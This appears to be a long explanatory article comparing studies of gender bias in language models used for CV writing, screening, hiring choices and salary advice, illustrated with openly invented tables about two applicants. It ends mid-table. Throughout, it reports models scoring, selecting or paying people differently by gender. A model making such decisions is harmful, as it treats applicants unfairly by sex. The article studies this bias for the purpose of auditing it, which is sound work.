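A program can reach 81% accuracy even when the CVs contain no obviously feminine or masculine phrases. Suppose a word appears in 30% of women's CVs and 20% of men's. Someone who guesses "woman" whenever the word appears, and "man" otherwise, will be right only 55% of the time. But a program that counts about sixty such words, each varying independently of the others, can reach roughly 81%, even though a recruiter comparing two of these CVs could notice nothing odd.

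For the same reason, the figure is a poor guide to how much harm the wording does. A classifier can use a harmless difference, such as a preference for one of two synonyms, as easily as a damaging one. Bot Mutiny also points out that the result applies to text from the experiment and doesn't show that employers could identify the gender of real applicants. People who use a model to draft a CV usually edit it, and their own facts and phrases would probably weaken the pattern.

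The differences in wording shrank when the researchers gave the models detailed information about the candidate's education and experience. This fits the case of Julia and Ben, whose backgrounds GPT-4 had to invent. The less information a model has about an applicant, the more it has to make up, and stereotypes are an easy source of details. However, detailed information did not remove the bias when the models scored the finished documents.

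### One document, two labels

If a CV written for a man scores higher than a CV written for a woman, the wording could be responsible, or the label, or both. Swapping the label on a fixed document separates them. This invented table does so for the two Harrises, with scores out of 100:

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| CV that the model wrote for Daniel | 75.0 | 73.8 |
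| CV that the model wrote for Laura | 74.2 | 73.0 |

The label alone lowers the score by 1.2 points in either row, and the wording alone lowers it by 0.8 in either column. Both reductions apply to Laura, so her score is 2 points below Daniel's.

Antipov reports both effects in the real experiment. The models could score the same document differently when the label changed from female to male, and the wording they had chosen while writing also affected the result. An ordinary gender-swap test would find only the first effect, because it holds the text constant. In the Harris example, it would measure 1.2 points of the gap and miss the other 0.8.

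An employer would have trouble finding the missing 0.8 points, because they come from whatever software Laura used to write her CV. The screening tool's maker can truthfully report that the tool would give each text the same score under any name. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), who presented an earlier version of the work under the same title as the registration, had already found that the bias against women grew when models both wrote and screened the applications.

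### Opposite gaps that cancel out

In occupations where the female share (the percentage of workers who are women) was under 10%, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where it was above 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. For a man's score of 75, that is a difference of about two points. Three invented occupations show what happens to the average:

| Occupation | Female share | Men's average score | Women's average score | Gap for women |
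|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 5% | 75.0 | 73.0 | −2.0 |
| Accountant | 55% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Nurse | 88% | 75.0 | 77.0 | +2.0 |
| All three | | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

An auditor who looked only at the last row would approve this system. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, considers this the most interesting part of the study. In his comments for SMC España, he compares the models to a mirror of the labour market and warns that an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. "Any" is a little too strong, since gaps that range from negative to positive are probably close to zero in some occupations.

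Carrasco Farré also thinks the cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It probably explains some of the disagreement, since a test on electricians and mechanics would show a bias against women, a test on nurses and receptionists would show one against men, and both results would be correct. But it cannot explain the studies that show an advantage for women across nearly all occupations.

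The project's earlier results also fit this explanation poorly. In December 2024 Elass and colleagues reported that the models discriminated against women, with larger effects in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. Two years later the average gap in scores was close to zero. The earlier version must have used other models, because none of the final six had been released yet. Newer models may have lost the general bias against women but kept the differences between occupations. A change in the mix of occupations could also have moved the average.

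A symmetrical pattern harms some applicants more than others. Suppose 1,000 people apply for each of the electrician and nursing jobs in the table, and women's share of the applicants matches their share of the occupation. Then 50 women apply to be electricians and 880 apply to be nurses. About 95% of these women apply for the job where the model favours women, and about 89% of the men apply for the job where it favours men. A system like this does little to most applicants, but it disadvantages the 50 women who want to be electricians and the 120 men who want to be nurses, and these are the applicants who would make the occupations less segregated.

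A model may do this because it treats being typical of electricians as a sign of being good at the job. Most text about electricians is about men, so a CV labelled as a woman's is slightly less like the examples the model learned from. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging a person by the average of a group, and some defend it as rational when little is known about the individual. That defence would not work here, because the share of women among electricians does not indicate whether this woman, who has eight years of wiring experience, is good at the job.

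Carrasco Farré concludes that employers and regulators should audit hiring software one occupation at a time. The EU's AI Act gives auditors a reason to look closely, since it classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. His advice is sound, but small samples and many separate tests make it harder to follow than it looks. For example, an auditor might have 30 women's CVs and 30 men's CVs for electricians, with scores that typically vary by about five points from one CV to the next. The margin of error on the gap between the women's and men's average scores would be about 2.5 points either way, so a real gap of two points could easily go unnoticed. An auditor who tests 98 occupations separately at the usual 5% significance threshold should also expect about five false alarms, even from a system with no bias.

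The auditor can reduce the problem by scoring the same CV under both labels, which removes the variation between documents, or by grouping occupations by female share. Grouping works only if the bias follows the female share. If a model disadvantages female surgeons and favours female dentists for reasons unrelated to that share, the two effects could cancel out within the group, as those for electricians and nurses do in the table.

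### From a lower score to a missed interview

A two-point gap matters most to people near the cut-off. In the hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first round of selection in occupations where under 10% of workers were women.

If 10,000 women applied for such jobs, about 480 fewer would get through than if they had the men's chances. If women are under 10% of applicants, as they are of workers, 10,000 applicants of both sexes would include fewer than 1,000 women, and the shortfall would be fewer than 48. The smaller number is closer to what an employer would see in its own records, where it would be easy to overlook.

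The size of the gap also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and women score two points lower on average. A cut-off that half the men pass is passed by 44.7% of the women, a gap of 5.3 points. If only a tenth of the men pass, 7.9% of the women do, and the gap shrinks to 2.1 points. But women are then about a fifth less likely than men to pass, compared with about a tenth at the lower cut-off. Any single figure, including 4.8 points, therefore depends on the cut-off and may not apply to a company with more applicants or fewer places.

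Carrasco Farré stresses that the differences are small and should be interpreted with caution. He is more worried about scale, because software could automatically apply the same small difference to thousands or even millions of applications. A woman who meets one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere and may well meet a fairer one, but if the next four employers use the same model, she may lose the same two points each time.

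The experiment was in English, used the American labour market as its reference, and did not follow real people through a recruitment process. It can show what the six models do with these documents, but not how many women missed an interview.

### What the models recommended as pay

When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for men with comparable details. On a salary of $5,000 a month, the difference is about $79 a month, or $948 a year. In occupations where women's and men's actual pay differs most, the difference reached about $186 a month.

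This view is compatible with the scores, which favoured women about as often as men, because the labour market has two gender patterns. Women and men do different jobs, and women earn less on average. A model that repeated the first pattern would favour each sex in the occupations where it is the majority, while a model that repeated the second would recommend less for women overall. The six models seem to have repeated both patterns.

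However, the models reproduced only part of the pay gap. Carrasco Farré notes that their 1.6% gap is far below the real one. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because part of the real gap exists because women and men work in different occupations, and a comparison within one occupation leaves that out. Even so, the PNAS study offers little evidence that models exaggerate pay differences, and they seem to repeat them in a weaker form.

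When the researchers used a woman's or a man's name instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still made less favourable recommendations for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite. A company that replaced one of the other five with GPT-5.4 could therefore reverse its bias without changing its prompts.

A salary recommendation can do damage even if no employer sees it. According to Antipov, the researchers worry that applicants will take the model's figure as an objective valuation of their work. If Laura Harris asks the model what salary to request and gets an answer $79 lower than Daniel's, she may ask for less at the interview. If the company then pays what she requested, no audit of its software would find the cause of her lower salary.

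In *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice*, Broderick (2026) reported in October on a study suggesting that a user's gender could change the advice. Different advice is not always worse. A model might suggest a more cautious request to a woman because it has learned from its training text that some employers react badly when women ask for more. That could be prudent for an individual woman, but if every woman followed the advice, it would help preserve the gender pay gap.

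### Job advertisements in India and CVs in Mexico

If models repeat the pattern of the job market, the same result should appear outside the United States and with other methods. Two studies suggest that it does, though their findings about the average differ.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 real online job postings from India and asked several mid-sized open models, for each posting, whether an equally qualified woman or man should get a callback for an interview. They then matched the job descriptions to a standard list of occupations to compare the recommendations across types of work.

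Women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations, such as construction, and higher rates in occupations associated with women, such as personal care. This pattern agrees with the PNAS study, but most of the models also favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs.

The method may explain some of the difference. The PNAS study used absolute decisions, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked for relative ones, which can turn a slight preference into a large gap. Their prompts gave the models a real advertisement but no detailed CVs to compare, so the models had little except gender to base a choice on. Their models were also smaller and older than most of the six in the PNAS study.

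The result for well-paid jobs is more troubling than the overall preference. Suppose a company is hiring a care assistant at $3,000 a month and a site manager at $5,000, and a model recommends the female candidate for the first job and the male candidate for the second. Men and women get the same number of callbacks, but the man's interview is for a job that pays two-thirds more.

The Mexican study is closer to a standard gender-swap test. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) constructed over 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market in six categories of occupation. They had a language model score each CV, then changed only the candidate's name and stated gender and had the model score it again. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher with a man's name and gender, and men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching scored higher with a woman's.

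Because everything else in the document stayed the same, wording cannot explain these differences. They correspond to the 1.2 points in the Harrises' table, and the 0.8 points from wording would not appear in this study. The study covers one model and six categories, too few to show whether the gap grows steadily with the female share or appears only in strongly stereotyped jobs. But it finds opposite effects at the two ends of that range, in a different country and with CVs the researchers designed themselves.

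### Do models steer women towards different jobs?

A model that repeated the gender pattern of the job market would suggest nursing more often to women and engineering more often to men when applicants asked which jobs to apply for. The evidence that models do this is weaker than the evidence on scores.

Ullasci and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest jobs to 24 simulated candidates, all Italian graduates under 35, whose gender and work experience varied. The model suggested much the same jobs to women and men but used different adjectives to describe the candidates. With only 24 profiles, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the jobs suggested. The difference in adjectives resembles the first stage of the PNAS study, where the models also described women and men differently within the same occupation.

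*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. It compared the five jobs that each of five models recommended for a man with the five it recommended for a woman with a matching CV. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of job titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles across the two. For example, two lists of five that share two titles contain eight different titles, so their index is 2/8, or 0.25. For CVs below senior level, the average index ranged from 0.127 for a Mistral model to 0.372 for GPT-4o-mini. The two lists had the same five titles in at most 5.7% of pairs.

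An index of 0.127 means that the lists typically share only about one job in five. This low overlap does not by itself show steering, because models answer with some randomness and two lists for the same man would also differ. When the researchers repeated prompts with GPT-4o-mini, they could not detect any further drop in overlap from changing the gender. The check was small, used different CVs and left out the other four models, so it does not rule out an effect. The index also counts only exact matches, so "operations manager" and "warehouse operations manager" would be two different jobs.

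The most prominent recommendations are consistent with the check. For every model and type of candidate, at least three of the five most prominent job titles were the same for women and men. GPT-3.5's top five included financial analyst, sales manager and operations manager for both.

The effect was likely weak because these prompts included a work history. Six years in accounts is an obvious basis for suggesting more accounting, so gender has less influence than when a model writes a CV from little more than an occupation. However, information about the candidate did not remove the bias in scoring, perhaps because a small influence can move a score by a point or two but seldom changes the choice of job title.

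### A mirror of workers or of their image?

Models could repeat what the job market is like or how people portray it, and the two are not the same. A study in *Nature* by Guilbeault and colleagues, described by Stanford University (2025), examined how online images and videos present women and men of different ages, and then how ChatGPT handles the same subject. The images and videos contained inaccurate stereotypes about older women, and language models repeated and amplified them.

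When ChatGPT wrote CVs for imaginary women, it made them younger and less experienced than the men. It also gave older men higher ratings, even when it started from the same initial information. This is a different problem from the one in the PNAS study, where women were described as friendly and helpful. Those adjectives may or may not influence an employer, but years of experience are often a formal requirement. If a model gives Laura Harris five years in logistics and Daniel seven, a correctly applied rule that requires six years will reject her.

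A real applicant would presumably correct the dates, so the direct risk is greatest where nobody checks them, such as in sample CVs, training material or artificial data for testing other software. An employer that tested its screening tool on a thousand CVs from ChatGPT might find that the women scored lower and conclude that they were less experienced. The researchers also criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters. A filter that blocks insults or openly sexist remarks is not designed to catch a CV with a graduation date two years too late.

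These results complicate Carrasco Farré's comparison with a mirror. If the stereotypes about older women are inaccurate, a model that repeats them reflects a distorted picture of the workforce. In the American data, it is hard to tell whether a model is repeating stereotypes or the actual makeup of the workforce, because the jobs in which people picture men are mostly jobs that men do. The Indian and Mexican studies don't separate the two either, since construction and truck driving are mostly male in all three countries and people picture them that way.

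A better test would use an occupation whose female share differs between countries. Most doctors are women in Latvia and men in the United States. If a model favoured women for a hospital post in Riga and men for the same post in Chicago, it would be following the local workforce. If it favoured men in both places, it would be applying a stereotype that doesn't fit Latvia, and an auditor who predicted the bias from the local female share would wrongly expect it to favour women in Riga.

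## The view that models favour women

Many experiments have found that language models favour women in most occupations, including those where most workers are men. If this is right, models have a general preference for women and a smaller tendency to favour each sex in occupations where it is the majority. Daniel Harris would then be the candidate at a disadvantage for the operations manager job.

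The finding dates back to at least 2023, when Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2 on 70 yes-or-no decisions about people in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. Claude 2 gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* also lists JobFair, a 2024 benchmark for gender bias in hiring, among the studies that found bias against men in CV scores. Before these studies, the best-known biased hiring system was Amazon's, which had penalised women.

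### Scores for 361,000 CVs

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs for entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, work history and skills at random from real-world distributions, then added a random name that suggested a sex and a race. The women's and men's CVs were equally good on average, so any gap in their average scores came from the names. The models were Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

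An and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same title gives detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Applicant | Average score compared with white men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.22 |
| White men | 0 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

Women scored 0.45 points higher than men overall, but the gap was 0.22 points between white women and white men and 0.68 between Black women and Black men. If Black men had scored the same as white men, the overall gap would have been 0.30, so about a third of the apparent preference for women was a penalty for Black men.

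These fractions of a point can affect who passes a cut-off. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of 0.22 could arise if one white woman in 22 got five points more than a similar man and the rest got the same. About 35% of applicants passed a cut-off of 80. Compared with white men, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely.

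VoxDev estimates that such gaps could affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used these tools only for entry-level jobs. The estimate is illustrative, because it applies one model's results at one cut-off to the whole labour force.

The gap persisted when the researchers added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without a statement about equal opportunity. They also split the 20 jobs at the median female share, and women scored higher in both halves. This result is the most direct evidence against the idea that the gap's direction depends on the occupation, although one or two of the ten jobs in each half could still show the opposite result.

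### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested how 22 models choose between two job candidates. Each model read a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and chose the better candidate. The model then saw the same pair with the names swapped, so that differences in quality would cancel out. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favoured women overall, and the models' combined choices favoured women in every profession, though the result for carpenters could have been due to chance.

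A rate of 56.9% would result if the woman's name decided about one choice in seven and the others split evenly. The names clearly caused the gap, because it disappeared when Rozado replaced them with neutral labels and used each label equally often for men and women. The rate rose to 58.9% when the CVs stated the candidate's gender as well as the name.

The gap almost vanished when the models rated each CV alone on a scale of 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a statistically clear difference. The invented results for the two Harrises followed the same pattern.

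A critic could say that Rozado's method exaggerates the problem, since real candidates are rarely so well matched. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) avoided this by comparing candidates with different qualifications. They gave each model 70,800 pairs covering 177 American occupations, stated every candidate's gender, race and disability status, and estimated how much each attribute affected the choice. Twenty models that had completed their training all favoured women, choosing them 13% more often than equally qualified men, a split of about 53 to 47. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as one more year of education.

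*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure, with women 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. Human employers seem to share this preference, but more weakly. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 experiments with fictitious applicants, published between 2005 and 2020, in which women received 4% more positive responses than men.

The preference also appears in some tests that do not compare candidates directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had models make a yes-or-no decision on one applicant at a time for real entry-level vacancies. Of the twelve models they dated to 2024 or later, ten favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points and two showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used a Japanese setting and found that women's names raised scores across five models, though the effect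 for Llama 3.3 70B could have been due to chance.

### Promotions, loans and layoffs

Rozado (2026) tested more than hiring decisions in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Twenty models chose between a woman and a man in 24 situations. In half, the person chosen got something desirable, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage. In the other half, the person chosen was laid off, evicted or blamed for a failed project. The models read a document about each person, and Rozado again repeated every comparison with the genders swapped.

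The models chose the woman in 56.4% of the favourable cases. The preference was statistically clear in ten of the twelve situations, and the two exceptions were medical. In the unfavourable cases, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time. The only unfavourable situation that showed a clear gap on its own was a dispute between partners, in which the models more often blamed the man.

A model that simply rated women more highly should have chosen men for layoffs about as often as it chose women for promotions. But the gap between men and women in the unfavourable cases was less than a quarter of the gap in the favourable ones. The models may be biased towards giving women opportunities but not towards penalising men. However, the models also tended to choose whoever came first in the prompt in the favourable cases, and this tendency was much weaker or absent in the unfavourable ones. Gender and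 order may both have mattered less there because the documents about layoffs and evictions made the right answer clearer. Rozado did not measure how closely matched the two documents were in each situation, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

### Software that acts on the top answer

Most of these studies used chat models, whose answers a person would probably read. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested decision models, which developers build for use inside other software. A decision model receives a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each. The software then acts on the most probable answer, perhaps by approving a loan or sending a complaint to a department. Havinga tested TypeSafe AI's Jev, released in September 2026, and five open models from Perplexity, Cloudflare, IBM, Liquid AI and the developer Jared Palmer. He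 found no bias measurements in the makers' documentation he checked.

The main test used the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues' study, with people of different ages, races and genders. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Havinga measured the gap in log-odds, which for a probability p are:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.10 to the log-odds raises the probability to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.10), or about 52.5%. The same addition has less effect on a probability near 0 or 100%. For example, it raises 90% only to about 90.9%.

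Five of the six models favoured women over men by 0.05 to 0.10. The sixth, Liquid AI's d1, favoured women by 0.018, which could be chance. The same five models also favoured non-binary people over men, in most cases by at least as much as they favoured women.

Changing a man to a woman altered the top answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs (about 1% to 3.5%), depending on the model. Most of these changes were to "yes", but Perplexity's model changed in both directions and d1 changed more often to "no". Some of Jev's changes were noise, because its top answer differed 1.4% of the time when Havinga resent the same request.

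Always taking a model's most likely answer can turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose a model gives Laura Harris a 51% chance of a "yes" and Daniel 49%, and the software processes a hundred pairs like them. If it picked answers at random according to those probabilities, about 51 women and 49 men would get a "yes". If it always takes the most likely answer, all the women get a "yes" and none of the men do. But if the probabilities are 91% and 90%, everyone gets a "yes" and the difference has no effect. Small differences therefore change outcomes only when the probabilities are close to 50%, which is probably why so few answers changed in Havinga's main test.

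The effect was much stronger when Havinga asked the models to guess who had written a child's phrase with no clue to gender. Cloudflare's model gave an average probability of 59% to "girl" rather than "boy", but 89% of its top answers that named either one were "girl".

#### What a confidence threshold removes

Makers of decision models recommend that software act only on confident answers. For a question with k options, Havinga calculated confidence as:

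confidence = (k × highest probability − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

He kept answers that scored at least 0.5, the example threshold in TypeSafe's documentation. With two options, the top answer needs a probability of 75% to pass, and with three it needs about 67%. This was a good safeguard for the decisions about people. Both answers passed in only one of the pairs where changing the gender changed the answer.

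The threshold did less well on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a standard test of stereotypes. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary, though the text doesn't reveal this. IBM's model named a person in 347 of 570 such questions about gender. About 264 of those answers fit the stereotype and 83 went against it. After the threshold was applied, about 180 stereotyped answers and 32 others remained, so the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85%.

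The model was evidently more confident when its guess fit a stereotype. Cloudflare's model showed the same rise, and Perplexity's went from 81% to 100%, though only 16 answers remained. For d1, the share fell from 72% to 67%. An employer who used such a threshold would get fewer unsupported guesses, but a larger share of those left would usually fit a stereotype.

This bias differs from a preference for women, since guessing that the woman was the secretary does not benefit her. But the same IBM model also gave women more favourable decisions. A model can evidently both stereotype women and favour them, so tests of stereotypes do not show whom it will favour in a decision.

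### Overcorrection or an old stereotype?

One explanation for the preference is overcorrection, in which an attempt to protect a group from bias ends up favouring it. Safety training contains many examples in which the good answer defends women against unfair treatment, and a model could learn from them to favour women when a case is unclear. VoxDev suggests that developers may have overcompensated when trying to remove bias. Rozado lists several other possible sources but tested none of them. They include the kinds of text developers choose for training, the views of the people who rate answers, and training data written by earlier models with the same bias.

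Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the cause. They compared ten models with earlier versions that had been trained on ordinary text but had not yet had the later training, which includes safety training and instruction-following. The advantage for women rose almost fivefold between the two versions, from 0.026 to 0.126 in log-odds. The advantage for Black candidates grew by a similar factor, while the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled.

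That difference between groups is consistent with overcorrection. Among the models tested, only the Olmo 3 family has fully public training data, and its safety examples include arguments for the equality of disabled people about a third less often than for that of women. The groups that gained are the ones defended more often in training. However, this compares only three groups in one family of models, and disability differs from gender and race in many other ways.

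The fivefold increase also overstates how much the later training changed the models' treatment of gender. Before that training, the models' choices were close to random, and little in a CV affected them. Afterwards, every qualification also carried three to five times as much weight. Wang and colleagues estimate that being a woman was worth about 1.2 years of education before the later training and 1.3 years after it. The weight of gender relative to each of the five qualifications they measured rose by between 10% and 48%. This suggests that much of the preference already existed in the earlier versions, but their near-random answers hid it. The later training did not remove the preference and probably added to it.

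#### Women as people to protect

The other main explanation is an older stereotype that women are gentle and deserve protection. Psychologists call this benevolent sexism, because it seems kind but treats women as weak. The stereotype is common in ordinary writing, so a model could learn it without any safety training.

Havinga looked for this stereotype by repeating an experiment that Fulgu and Capraro ran on GPT-4 in 2024. He asked the models how acceptable it would be to harass, abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. All six rated violence against a man as more acceptable than the same violence against a woman. For harassment, the gap was 1.7 points in Jev and 2.8 in Perplexity's model, compared with 2.3 in the original study of GPT-4. The gap also appeared with other threats, such as a pandemic or a kidnapped child. Without any threat, the gap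 for these three acts ranged from almost nothing to 0.22 points. People make similar judgements, a tendency some researchers call moral chivalry.

The gap already existed in the models from which three of the decision models were built, but this is only weak evidence that the older stereotype comes from ordinary text. Two of the three starting models appear from their names to be ordinary chat models, which would already have had safety training. The third, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, appears to be an early version without it. Its gap for harassment averaged 0.59 points across five threats, compared with 1.09 in the decision model built from it. Qwen3.5-4B-Base was also unreliable, because when a phrase explicitly described a boy, it attributed the phrase to a girl in 37% of its answers. Havinga did not give the starting models the decisions about loans and visas, so he could not check whether they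 also preferred women in those decisions.

Some of the hiring results are hard to explain by a wish to protect women. Such a wish should matter most when someone is about to lose a job or a home, but Rozado found almost no gap in those cases. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women was smaller among candidates with no work experience, who seem to need help most. The advantage was also larger in better-paid occupations. This pattern appeared only after the later training and looks more like the influence of arguments for getting women into senior jobs. The tendency to blame the man in a dispute between partners fits the protective stereotype better, though, and both causes could affect the same model.

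Researchers could investigate the causes of these two effects by asking one model the same questions about hiring and harm at several stages of its training. If the preference in hiring appeared only when safety training began, but the gap in the harm questions was there from the start, the two would probably have different causes. A better test would be to train two copies of a model and leave the examples about gender equality out of one. If overcorrection is the cause, that copy should favour women less.

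Testing dangerous jobs would also help distinguish the two explanations, which make opposite predictions about them. A model that protects women should be less likely to recommend Laura Harris for mining or night patrol, while one that has overcorrected should be especially likely to recommend her, since few women do such work. None of the hiring studies described here varied danger separately from pay and the share of women in the job.

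### Why studies disagree about the direction

The studies in this section seem to contradict the November 2026 PNAS study, in which women lost in male-dominated occupations and gained in female-dominated ones. The conflict is smaller if we separate two parts of the result:

women's advantage = general level + slope × female share

The slope is how much women's advantage grows as an occupation's female share rises, and the general level is the advantage or disadvantage women have across all occupations. In Rozado's first study, models chose women more often in professions with more women, with a correlation of 0.48, but the general level was high enough that women did at least as well as men in every profession. In the PNAS study, the slope ran in the same direction but the average gap was about zero, so women were at a disadvantage in the occupations with the lowest female share.

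Wang and colleagues' estimates show how later training could turn one pattern into the other. At average wages and employment, the advantage for women in log-odds was:

| | Occupation with the lowest female share | Occupation with the highest female share |
|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| After later training | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The training raised the level nearly everywhere but changed the slope little. The slope was statistically clear only before the training, but the difference between the two slopes could easily be chance, so this is not evidence that training removed the slope. An and colleagues found that women gained in both halves of their job list, which is also compatible with a slope, since the level could have been high enough to hide it.

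Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, however, reports that gender gaps in software that retrieves CVs matching a job description did not necessarily follow the makeup of the workforce. It remains unclear why the overall gap favours women in many studies, is near zero in some and favours men in others.

#### Newer and older models

Gao and colleagues attribute the differences to model generations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model they tested, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while most later models favoured women. The four models from 2026 ranged from 0.7 points in favour of women to 0.1 in favour of men, so the preference for women may be shrinking. This could help explain the zero average in the PNAS study, which used mostly recent models.

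But An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women. Both studies tested this model, so its age cannot explain why they disagree. Both also used names as the cue, entry-level jobs and one applicant at a time, but their thresholds were very different. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so the result depends on who fell in the bottom tenth. An and colleagues' cut-off of 80 selected the top third. If women's scores were slightly higher on average but also more spread out, women could be overrepresented both among the best candidates and among the rejected. The prompts also differed, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Neither team tried the other's prompt, which would be a simple way to test whether the prompts explain the disagreement.

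Llama 3.3 70B is another problem for an explanation based on generations. It is one of the six models in the PNAS study, but it favoured women by 0.5 points in Gao and colleagues' test.

#### Names, wording and job advertisements

A stronger gender cue seems to enlarge a preference without reversing it, at least in Rozado's study, where stating the candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen by two percentage points. The wording of the CV is a more promising explanation. Rozado's study and the one by Gao and colleagues used the same text for women and men, so descriptions such as "supportive" or "people manager" could not put women at a disadvantage. The PNAS study included CVs with different wording, so women in it could score lower because of such descriptions.

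*Before a Human Reads the Name* shows that such wording matters for pay. It gave five models the same work histories in women's and men's versions, with different names, pronouns and descriptions. Every model gave the men's versions higher average salary estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. A smaller experiment with four of the models varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in every case. A man's name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only half of the cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. None of these studies shows that wording can turn a preference for women into a preference for men in hiring, but the size of the effect makes it plausible.

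The wording of the job advertisement could also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared advertisements written in assertive, competitive language with ones that emphasised cooperation. On average, six models scored men higher than women with the assertive advertisements (6.85 against 6.72), but women higher than men with the cooperative ones (7.53 against 7.11). If advertisements for male-dominated jobs are more assertive, their language could produce part of the slope. The drop in women's scores with assertive language was statistically clear for the six models together, but for only three of them individually, and the smaller drop in men's scores could have been due to chance. A further analysis in the same study did not reproduce the penalty for women.

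#### Choosing people and estimating their pay

A model can also favour women in one task and men in another. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's callback rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but in *Before a Human Reads the Name* its pay estimates were $899 higher for men on average. The two results are not fully comparable, because only the pay study varied the wording.

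Still, results for hiring and pay might be expected to differ, because "Who is the better candidate?" calls for a judgement, while "What salary would this person earn?" can be read as a request to predict the labour market, where men earn more. A model could therefore predict lower pay for women without rating them as less able. The prediction does harm if a company uses it to set salaries. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same model what a candidate is likely to earn and what the candidate should be paid.

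#### Scores, yes-or-no answers and forced choices

The type of answer probably explains the size of the gaps more than their direction. A forced choice enlarges any preference a model has, so it cannot by itself explain why Rozado's models chose women while most of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's chose men. The amount of information in the prompt is a more likely explanation. Rozado's models received two full CVs, while those in the Indian study received few details about the applicants and may have relied on which gender usually does the job. This would also fit the PNAS study's finding that detailed information reduced stereotyped wording, but no study here varied the amount of information and measured whether the direction of a hiring preference changed.

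A model can show a gender gap in its scores but not in its yes-or-no decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap in Gao and colleagues' callbacks, yet in the Japanese study it scored women higher by about 0.3 standard deviations. If a model would call back anyone who scores above 70, raising a woman's score from 82 to 83 doesn't change the decision. The studies also differed in country, CVs and prompts, which may explain part of the difference in results. An employer who switched from callbacks to ranked scores could therefore introduce a gender gap without changing the model.

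## The view that audits measure the test as much as the model

The studies with conflicting results about which gender benefits also differ in their models, CVs, gender cues and answer formats, so comparing them cannot show which differences cause the conflict. Some researchers think that much of it comes from the tests. On this view, whether a model looks biased, and against whom, depends partly on whether it has to give a score, a ranking or a sum of money, and on how obvious the test's purpose is.

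### Charity appeals in three formats

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested the same models on the same claimants in three formats. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and added names that suggested a race and a gender. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones in the ratings, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones in the rankings. A researcher who used only one of these formats would have found only one of these biases.

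That reversal concerned race. Women and men got similar ratings. In the open version of the money-allocation task, models received two appeals that differed only in whether the name was a woman's or a man's. Most models split the money equally almost every time, and the average gap was $25.

In the disguised version, the two appeals told different stories. Lukk used four prompts for each pair of stories, as in this example with the two Harrises:

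| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laura, car accident | Daniel, lost job |
| 2 | Daniel, car accident | Laura, lost job |
| 3 | Laura, lost job | Daniel, car accident |
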